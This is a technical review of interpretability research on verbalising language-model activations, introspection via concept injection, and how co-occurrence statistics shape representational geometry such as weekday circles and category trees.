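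h′ = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), the rescaled vector is (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9). Rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different sources, including differences between two hidden states.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about instructions that a chatbot had received, such as to adopt a formal tone. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose states it had received. Any text can supply examples of the third kind, and the right answer is never among the tokens that produced the states.

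A verbaliser might succeed by recovering the input text and answering from that. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues used models with knowledge that was missing from the prompt. They fine-tuned models on the tastes of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle the internal states from a prompt that contained only a person's name. When asked for a favourite food, sport or other preference, the oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training. In another test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method that used internal states was right 4% of the time.

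These results show that an oracle can recover more from a vector than the words of the prompt. But Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrong, and that it answers even when its confidence is low because it was not trained to express uncertainty. The answer may also come from the oracle's own knowledge rather than the vector. For example, an oracle asked about a favourite food will name one whether or not the vector contains it.

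### From a vector to text and back

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows the full contents of a hidden state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by training two models together: a verbaliser that turns a vector into a description, and a reconstructor that turns the description back into a vector. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, Anthropic says an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

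Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, set out the details before criticising the method. The verbaliser is a copy of the model that receives the hidden state h where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes four or five short fragments. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads the fragments and produces an estimate ĥ. The usual measure of success is

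variation explained = 1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to the mean state)

If the two averages are 3 and 10, the descriptions explain 0.7 of the variation. For three Claude models, this fraction was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure doesn't require readable English, so the two models could learn a code that people can't read. Training was also unstable when both models began as plain copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained them on Claude-written summaries of the text that came before each hidden state. During later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's style close to what it had learned from the summaries.

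In a test with rhyming couplets, the model intended to finish the second line with "rabbit", according to the description produced at the end of the first. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which shows that the edit had produced a direction that affects the model's choice of rhyme.

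### Descriptions that identify a vector without being true of it

Few descriptions get such a test, and Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't replace it. Suppose a description has two parts: the state occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the vector. Replacing the second part with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector. Šekrst and Geld compare this to Kripke's point that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving its meaning. For example, "metre" doesn't mean "the length of a certain stick in Paris", even though that stick once fixed the length of a metre.

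There is some evidence that reconstruction depends on whether descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the input text from descriptions, and deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims on the right topic also did more harm than deleting false claims on other topics. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to closeness of topic, which is merely correlated with truth. They add that the rate of invented details stayed flat during training, whereas an objective that penalised false claims should have lowered it.

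Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the problem using a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the verbaliser's description of one hidden state with competing descriptions. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and the description whose vector had the higher cosine similarity with the real state won. This test should favour the method, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser and a human reader would not have the real state for comparison.

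| Competing description | How often the original won |
|---|---|
| Description of a state from another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Original with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| Original with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0% to 50.9%, depending on the method |

The 95% confidence interval for the middle row runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. In one conversation, the original description made nine claims, one of which was that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The false version changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Reconstructions from the original descriptions were already about 22 degrees from the real state, and such a change moved them only 0.06 degrees further away on average. Light rewording that kept every claim true moved them 1.78 degrees further away, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to whether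 the claims were true.

The experiment is small, with 35 conversations in the middle row, and it assumes that the verbaliser's original description was true, though a check with a language model did confirm that the false versions had changed in meaning. More seriously, the hidden state may not record whether the user meant trademarks or copyright. If it doesn't, the question can't be settled from the vector, and the reconstructor isn't at fault. A different method of comparing the vectors might also work better. A trained probe on the reconstructor's output distinguished original descriptions from superficially altered ones with a score of 0.903, against 0.533 for the cosine, but Denamganaï hadn't yet tried it on the false claims.

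Denamganaï also reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner that doesn't depend on the cosine test. They trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another whose initial training used implausible descriptions. The two explained almost the same share of the variation (0.70 and 0.68), but a language model judged 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second one's. The judge may be unreliable, but a tenfold difference in plausibility with almost equal reconstruction is strong evidence that the objective doesn't select for truth.

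### Attempts to reduce invented details

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, split an oracle's work into two steps. One model rebuilds the source text from its last hidden state without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. If an answer is wrong, people can read the rebuilt text to see whether the information was already missing.

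To make the rebuilt texts more accurate, they sampled eight versions of each and trained the model to prefer those with a high reward:

reward = a × (gist score) + b × (detail score) + c × (match of names and numbers)

where the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The last term counts against invented names. With hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the gist score of a small rebuilding model from 0.346 to 0.625 and its detail score from 0.433 to 0.623. The best earlier method scored 0.454 and 0.531. On clinical summaries, a kind of text absent from training, the new method invented patients' names far less often than verbalisers trained on questions.

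Training also raised the share of highly repetitive outputs from 1.5% to 36.6%. Because the same language model supplied the rewards and graded the main test, part of the gain may reflect that model's biases. More importantly for naming, the reward concerns the source text, so even a perfect reconstruction of a request for a rhyme about a hungry rabbit would not reveal that the model was planning to end on "rabbit".

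Two other proposals address this more directly. Denamganaï suggests rewarding descriptions for outperforming closely matched false ones, which current training never requires. Šekrst and Geld would report what identifies a state separately from what supposedly explains it, and treat the explanation as a hypothesis until it passed a test like the one with the rabbit and the mouse. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstructed vector, the reconstruction score is no evidence for that claim.

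### Asking the model itself

A model may be able to name a vector in its own hidden states without a second network. A fluent answer is weak evidence of this, because models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore put known concepts into the hidden states of Claude models and checked whether the models' reports matched.

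Lindsey computed a vector for each of 50 words by taking the hidden state just before the model's answer to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average state for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the vector to the residual stream while the model answered. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. Without this last condition, a model could succeed by first writing about bread and then inferring the injection from its own text.

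Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Steering doesn't seem to simply make the model more likely to say yes, because the share of yes answers didn't rise when Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the right answer was no. The model also still reported injections 18% of the time when the prompt invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests it wasn't reporting them just to mention the word. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100. The words it gave for them followed no pattern, so it could apparently detect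 an injection and still make up the name.

Most trials failed, and the model often did not detect weak injections. In one trial with "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the concept dominated the response. After an injection of "dust", for example, the model reported a speck of dust. Lindsey also warns that only the detection and the name can be checked. The model's added claims that a thought feels intrusive or overly intense may be made up.

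### Detecting an injection and naming it

When a model detects an injected concept and names it correctly, the naming is in one respect less impressive than the detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that it is no surprise that a model with a "bread" vector in a late layer can write "bread". The vector directly raises the score of that word. To say that something has been injected, the model must detect that its state doesn't fit the context.

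The paper examined 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 3 27B and found that detecting an injected concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms. The model detected a concept most often when the researchers injected its vector in the middle layers. To measure naming alone, they began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, and let the model fill in the topic. Naming improved as the injection moved towards the last layers.

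A group of features that the paper calls gates promotes the answer "no" by default. An injected vector activates many features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the strongest gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while forced naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

The model detected 242 of the concepts in at least 32% of trials and the other 258 less often. One direction accounted for part of the difference. Concepts further along it tended to have vectors that strongly raise the score of their own name, but this didn't explain detection by itself.

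How often a model reports an injection also depends on how it was trained to describe itself. Before any chat training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished model made no false reports, but it detected only 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength. When the researchers deleted the direction for refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8%, and the model both detected the injection and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%, though false reports also rose to 7.3%. A low success rate may therefore partly reflect a trained habit of denying internal states.

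In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by injecting the concept only during an earlier exchange and removing it before they asked about it. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B then answered "yes" with a probability of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. After the model had read a document on how it might access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. Some of this difference may be a general effect of uncertainty, since injections also shifted the answers to misleading questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

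They also had the model choose the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most favourable of 24 prompts, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". This resembles Claude's success with abstract nouns, and we might expect a model specialised in code to do well with "programming". The cat vectors did make the model talk about cats when used for ordinary steering, so they were not simply faulty. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read these choices from a layer near the end of the network, and the signal faded in the last few layers, so the model's internal state can contain more information about the concept than its answer shows.

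Success on such tasks may also require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the hidden states of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one it was. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a linear probe found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. The probe was also right 37.2% of the time in a network with random parameters, so the architecture accounts for part of the trace that the alteration leaves. A model that learns to report such an obvious trace need not have access to anything else about its own processing. This task tests whether a model can locate an injection, but the same caution applies to naming the injected concept, because an injected concept vector is much stronger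 and cleaner than most of what a hidden state normally contains.

### What makes a name more than a handle

A handle only has to identify the right vector. "Feature 4,812" does that perfectly without describing what the vector represents, and a description that is chosen over those from other conversations may do little more. One test proposed earlier for a "dog" direction was whether people predict its activity better from the right label than from a wrong one. The results for labels and verbalisers show that the wrong label must be close in meaning to the right one. People should have to predict the activity better from "dogs" than from "terriers", "pets" or "the word 'dog'", on texts chosen because these labels lead to different predictions.

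Even a label that fits better than the alternatives describes only when the direction is active. To also describe what the direction does, it must predict the result of an intervention that could prove it wrong, as the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" could have done. A model's own report has to meet the same standard. Claude's answer "bread" counts as a name because Lindsey knew which vector was present. For a state that arose in ordinary use, someone would have to identify the vector by other means.

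## Adjacency: what nearness between representations means

When nobody knows the right name for a vector, researchers can look for clues in the known vectors near it. A direction close to those for "terrier" and "poodle" probably has something to do with dogs. This reasoning assumes that nearness is a sign that the concepts are related. But whether two vectors count as near depends on how researchers measure nearness, and vectors can be near for reasons that have little to do with what the concepts have in common.

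### Near compared with what

Researchers usually measure nearness by cosine similarity or by the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosines mislead when all the vectors share a large common part, as hidden states tend to. Suppose the states are (10, 2) for "dog", (10, 1) for "cat" and (10, −3) for "carburettor". The cosine is 0.995 for dog and cat and 0.88 for dog and carburettor, so even unrelated words look similar, nearly all because of the shared 10. The average of the three states is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, −3). Dog and cat now have a cosine of 1, and dog and carburettor have a cosine of −1.

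The answer depends on which vectors go into the average. If we average only dog and cat, we get (10, 1.5), and subtracting that leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), whose cosine is −1. Both results are reasonable, since dogs and cats are alike compared with car parts and different compared with each other. A cosine is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers say what they subtracted.

Subtracting one average from every vector doesn't change the distances between them. Distances mislead for a different reason, which is that the part the vectors share varies with context. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and recorded the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token. The averages for the seven days formed a ring. But the states for each day were scattered around their average by 0.65 of the ring's radius,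 while the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 of a radius apart. The state for a Tuesday in one text could therefore easily lie nearer to the Wednesday average than to the Tuesday average.

They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, and subtracted from each state the average of the seven states that shared its context. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius. Most of the original scatter was therefore not specific to Tuesday, because the context had shifted all seven days in the same way.

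### Related words and similar things

Even after careful centring, two words may be near each other because they appear in the same texts, not because they stand for similar things. *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) gives the example of a physical key and a password, which are closely related because both give access. But WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of kinds, puts them in completely different branches. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can also be near each other, since they fit into many of the same sentences.

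The example's third word, "encryption", is closely related to "password" because both concern data security, but it has little to do with a physical key. Angles between vectors can't fully reproduce this pattern. If "key" is 30 degrees from "password" and "password" is 30 degrees from "encryption", then "key" is at most 60 degrees from "encryption". Relatedness has no such limit, because each pair can be related in a different respect. A model could avoid this limit by comparing only part of each vector at a time, roughly as the concept lens did when it kept meaning and weakened spelling. Then no single distance between two whole vectors would measure how closely the model relates the words.

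### Category trees

Some researchers have looked for a more specific arrangement, in which the vectors follow the tree of categories: birds under animals, animals under organisms. The later paper by Park and others, which extended the causal inner product to hierarchies, derives this arrangement from what a concept vector should do. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, summarise the reasoning. Steering from "fish" to "bird" should change which animal the text is about, but not how likely it is to be about an animal. The vector for birds should therefore be the vector for animals plus something at right angles to it:

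(bird − animal) · animal = 0

In Google's Gemma 2B, the cosines for real pairs of a category and its parent were indeed close to zero.

The objection from Golechha and others was that the same pattern appears when random vectors replace the model's own. A small calculation suggests why. Give "robin", "eagle", "trout" and "salmon" four vectors of length one at right angles to each other, as random vectors in high dimensions nearly are, and let the vector of a category be the average of its words. Then

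bird = (½, ½, 0, 0)

animal = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

bird − animal = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼)

and the dot product of the last two is zero. The right angle appears because the average for animals already includes the birds, whatever the model has or hasn't learned about either.

Nava and Wyart compared real parents with randomly assigned ones and found that the wrong parents gave angles far from 90 degrees. This doesn't answer the objection, because random vectors behave the same way. If we give four plant words their own random vectors, the cosine between (bird − plant) and plant is −0.58. Park and others estimate category vectors by a more elaborate method than averaging, so this calculation may not match their numbers exactly. But it shows that right angles alone are poor evidence of a learned hierarchy.

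### Circles of weekdays and months

Weekdays have a different structure, since Sunday leads back to Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and asked when two dimensions should be treated as a single feature. If places vary independently in latitude and longitude, the two can be treated as separate quantities. Dog breeds can also be treated separately if each breed has its own dimension and only one is active at a time. Engels and colleagues call an arrangement irreducible if no shift or rotation of the axes turns it into either of these cases. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate always narrows the other down to at most two values.

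They looked for such arrangements by grouping sparse autoencoder features whose vectors had high cosine similarity, then examining the part of each hidden state that a group reconstructs. When they ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on their measures of irreducibility, the groups for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years were all in the top 28.

They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday.

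| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day questions and 12 of the month questions right, so GPT-2 has the circular representations but can't do the task. An orderly arrangement of representations therefore doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

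For the other two models, the researchers gave day number k the position

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and trained a linear probe to read this position from the hidden state at the day's name. Then they moved the state to another day's position and replaced everything else in it with the average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole state from a prompt with the other day. These two dimensions therefore contain most of what later layers need to know about which day the question mentions.

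Models whose representations of the days form a circle don't necessarily add days by moving around it. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Sheridan Feucht and others report that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. The model may use the circle to identify the starting day without using its shape to compute the sum.

### Four seasons in a table

Nobody tells a language model to put the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often words occur near each other. Their argument begins with a large table that has a row and a column for every word. The entry for words i and j is

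M = (P_ij − P_i × P_j) / (½ × (P_ij + P_i × P_j))

where P_ij is the probability that the two occur close together, and P_i × P_j is what that probability would be if they had nothing to do with each other. Words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts get 0. Words that do so three times as often get 2 × (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 1.

Word2vec and similar programs learn approximately the leading eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying the table by it gives the same list scaled by a factor called the eigenvalue. The leading eigenvectors are those with the largest eigenvalues. A word's embedding consists of its entries in the leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

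A table for the four seasons is small enough to work through by hand. Let each season have the value 3 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. Real entries never exceed 2, but scaling the whole table doesn't change its eigenvectors.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
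| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The list (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 3 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 3. The spring row gives 1 − 1 = 0, the summer row −3 and the autumn row 0. The result, (3, 0, −3, 0), is three times the original list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, one of four independent eigenvectors.

| Eigenvector (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
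|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 5 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 3 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 |

The constant eigenvector gives every season the same number. This is the common part again, and subtracting the mean removes it. The next two eigenvectors place the seasons in calendar order on a circle, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The last and weakest eigenvector raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. Because the two middle eigenvalues are equal, any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane would work equally well. The table therefore determines the plane and the circle, but not a direction for winter versus summer.

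The circle came from two facts about the table: neighbouring seasons have higher values than opposite ones, and it makes no difference which season one starts from. Karkada and colleagues prove the general case. If the entries depend only on how far apart two words are in a cycle, the eigenvectors are waves that go around the cycle a whole number of times. For months, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval, and the size of the wave that goes around n times is then proportional to

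√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The slowest waves are the largest, so they dominate a two-dimensional picture, and the faster ones add ripples in further dimensions.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested the assumption about intervals on the names of months in a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The interval between two months alone explained 87% of the variation in the table's entries. Years don't wrap around as months do, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, that curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that their table entries no longer depend only on the interval between years.

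### Trees from the same table

Nava and Wyart apply the same reasoning to categories. They assume that words co-occur less the more steps separate them in WordNet. As a small example, let "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" have the value 4 with themselves, 2 with the other member of their branch and 1 with the members of the other branch. The eigenvectors are then

| Eigenvector (bird, fish, flower, tree) | Eigenvalue |
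|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 2 |

After the constant part, the strongest pattern separates animals from plants, and weaker patterns separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart prove that in any tree where each category splits into two equal branches, broad divisions come before the finer ones within them if the entries are positive and fall with distance.

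This prediction allows a better test than the right angles did. The researchers sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted leading eigenvectors with those of the real vectors, both for word2vec-style embeddings and for the output vectors of Gemma 2B. The match was clearly better than when they shuffled the vectors among the words. Shuffling random vectors would make no difference on average, so the objection from random vectors doesn't apply here. They conclude that the near-right angles in Gemma don't require any special mechanism for categories. But their trees used only words that could be assigned a single meaning, and the theory doesn't yet cover words whose meaning depends on context.

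### Taking away the evidence that months belong together

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often months occur together. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they set the entry for every pair of months in the co-occurrence table to what chance would predict. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

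The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". In a second test, the table contained only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, still without the entries for pairs of months, and the circle reappeared. It didn't reappear when the researchers used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead. They also prove that the circle is robust because the leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words in the vocabulary, while the number of altered entries stays at 12 × 12, so the alteration matters less as the number of seasonal words increases.

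January and February can therefore be near each other even if no text mentions both. This weakens the worry about "key" and "password" a little, because nearness can come from appearing in similar contexts and not just from appearing together. Some worry remains, because words for quite different kinds of things can also appear in similar contexts. "Ski" and "December" are both associated with winter, but one refers to a sport and the other to a month.

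### How far the predictions hold in large models

These derivations apply to word2vec and similar programs. For transformers, researchers have only compared the theory's predictions with observed representations. In hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months, an open curve of years, and patterns for the American states that vary smoothly across the map. They also found that some results differ from the theory because of how the model splits text into tokens. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735 and 1835 have similar hidden states despite being a century apart. Among the American states, the strongest pattern reflected whether the name has two tokens, as "New York" does, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

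Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. In 371 chorales by Bach, how often two chords occur together depends mainly on their musical relation and hardly on the key. The theory predicts each chord's position from this regularity, and the predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the embeddings learned from the same chorales. For stars and other objects in the night sky, the theory predicts a series of increasingly fine patterns on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in five of the seven language models they examined.

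Because the results agree across such different subjects, simple statistics of the training text plausibly shape nearness in large models too. This also limits what we can infer about a model from nearness. If a program that only factors a table of word counts arranges the months in a circle, finding the circle in Llama is weak evidence that Llama understands anything about the calendar.

### Steering around the circle and across it

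Interventions can test whether the arrangement affects the model's behavior. In the seasons example, a straight line from winter at (1, 0) to summer at (−1, 0) passes through (0, 0), which is equally far from all four seasons. A path along the circle passes through spring. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B.

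Researchers asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the hidden states at layer 28 for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the state from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes words unrelated to the question became more likely than any answer of the right kind.

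To measure this, they also fitted a curve through the probabilities the model gives without intervention and added up how far each steered path deviated from that curve.

| Concept | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also started from a natural sequence of output probabilities and searched for hidden states that would produce it, without using the fitted curve of states. For weekdays, the states they found matched the path along the curve with a score of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, while the straight line scored 0.42.

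Another of their results is weaker evidence than it looks. For ages, the distance between two hidden states along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the distance between the corresponding outputs along the curve of outputs. The straight-line distance between the states had a correlation of only 0.36. But distances along a curve add up, so if two curves pass through the same ages in the same order with fairly even spacing, the distances along them will correlate almost perfectly whatever shape the curves have. The steering experiments are better evidence because steering along the straight path could have worked, but it didn't.

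The same contrast appears when the concept is plainly continuous. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from Goodfire, the company behind the study, describes a small network that predicts the next image of a car driving in a valley. Its vectors for the car's position lie on a curve. Moving the vector along this curve moves the car smoothly up and down the hill. Moving it in a straight line garbles the image, and where the line crosses another part of the curve, the car jumps to that position.

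### Between Monday and Tuesday

A curve fitted through the seven weekday clusters also covers the gaps between them, but the fit alone doesn't show that points in those gaps represent anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral 7B, the state for "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday, and the state for "very late on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Wednesday, as if the circle represented time continuously.

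Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but argue that the model represents the time of day separately, not as positions between the weekdays. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The strongest evidence comes from sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", where the model has to supply an hour. Moving the state up to halfway towards the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it by the same amount off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours.

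A state between Monday and Tuesday might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. To test this, the researchers wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly they favoured one day. As the two days became equally likely, the state stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the ring, rather than around the ring towards the other day. Its average radius was 21% to 27% smaller than for sentences that made the day clear.

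Their steering results also differ from Wurgaft and colleagues', and the difference depends on the layer. When they moved the state around the ring at layer 28, the output changed smoothly. At layer 2 it changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Few layers remain after layer 28, so the change passes almost directly into the output probabilities, and a smooth mixture of two vectors gives a smooth mixture of two answers. After layer 2, the many remaining layers can pull the state towards the nearest day. The seven regions of low sensitivity also extend inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gives the paper its title. This fits an earlier test by Engels and colleagues, who put Mistral's state at many points inside and outside the circle and found that the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

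Gupta and colleagues treat low sensitivity to small changes as a sign that a region contains natural states, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how reliable this sign is. Part of the sevenfold pattern also comes from the scores of the weekday names themselves, though some of it remained when the researchers excluded them. The conclusion may be specific to weekdays, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. The car in the valley can be anywhere between two positions, and its network produced sensible images for those in between. Colours and temperatures may be more like the car's position than like weekdays.

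The representations of the days really are ordered around a ring, and following the ring gives better control than cutting across it. But a point halfway between two representations doesn't necessarily stand for something halfway between the two concepts.

### Features that cover a curve piece by piece

A sparse autoencoder describes every hidden state with straight directions, so it can only approximate a curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways it can do so. In compact capture, the same few features are active everywhere on the curve and act as its coordinates. In shattering, each stretch of the curve has its own feature, as if there were one for Monday and another for Tuesday. In dilution, which lies between these two, many features overlap and no small group of them accounts for the curve.

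On artificial data, which outcome they got depended on how many features could be active at once. They then trained five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. Adding features improved the reconstruction of a curve until the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Each feature covered a limited region, and the regions overlapped.

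Labels for individual features can miss what the features represent together. According to Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one feature on the temperature curve has the label "Cold weather and its effects", and another at the far end has a label about extreme heat. Both labels may be right, but neither shows that the features are parts of one scale. The labels are even less informative for a curve of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore". Goodfire lists 23 features that reconstruct it, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", and human evolutionary history. None of the labels mentions the rhyme that the words share.

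Nearness between features isn't a reliable way to tell which ones belong to the same concept either. Engels and colleagues had found their circles by grouping features with similar vectors. Bhalla and colleagues compared this with several alternatives on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Grouping by similar vectors failed to separate the three concepts. Grouping features that are active together more or less often than their overall frequencies would predict worked better. For example, a feature for cold weather and one for extreme heat may point in quite different directions and almost never be active together, and that rarity is a sign that they belong to one scale. The test was small, but the reasoning is sound. The method also found a curve that the researchers hadn't been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

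Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves explain several known problems with sparse autoencoders. Different training runs may divide the same curve in different places, which could account for some of the unstable features in GPT-2. Steering with a single feature can also push a state off the curve instead of along it.

Whether one feature can represent one concept depends on the concept. If the weekdays are seven separate states, a feature active only on Tuesdays would be a good representation of Tuesday, and shattering would be the right result. Temperature is different, because "cold" is only part of it and the boundary between two features may fall anywhere. Years are even harder to match to single features. Most of the autoencoders learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so become active once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Identifying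 1987 therefore requires reading at least two features together.

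## How context rearranges the relations between concepts

The circle of weekdays reflects text in which the days follow their usual order. But a prompt can place Friday right after Monday, or use "mouse" to mean the computer device. The right answer then depends on relations other than those most common in the training data. If nearness between hidden states shows how a model relates concepts, the states should move in such cases. Several groups have tested whether they do and whether the model uses the new arrangement, and their results seem to conflict.

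### Selecting a sense or building one

"Bank" has two unrelated meanings, which linguists call homonymy. "Book" is polysemous because its senses are related: a book can fall on someone's toe or be heart-breaking. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) compares three theories of how such words work. In the first, people store a list of senses and pick from it. This suits "bank", but people process homonymous and polysemous words differently, and they keep giving words like "book" new senses that a fixed list would miss. In the second, people store one core meaning and modify it to fit the occasion. The third treats meaning as a continuous space, where a word like "book" covers a region and each use is a point in that region. The word need not have a core meaning.

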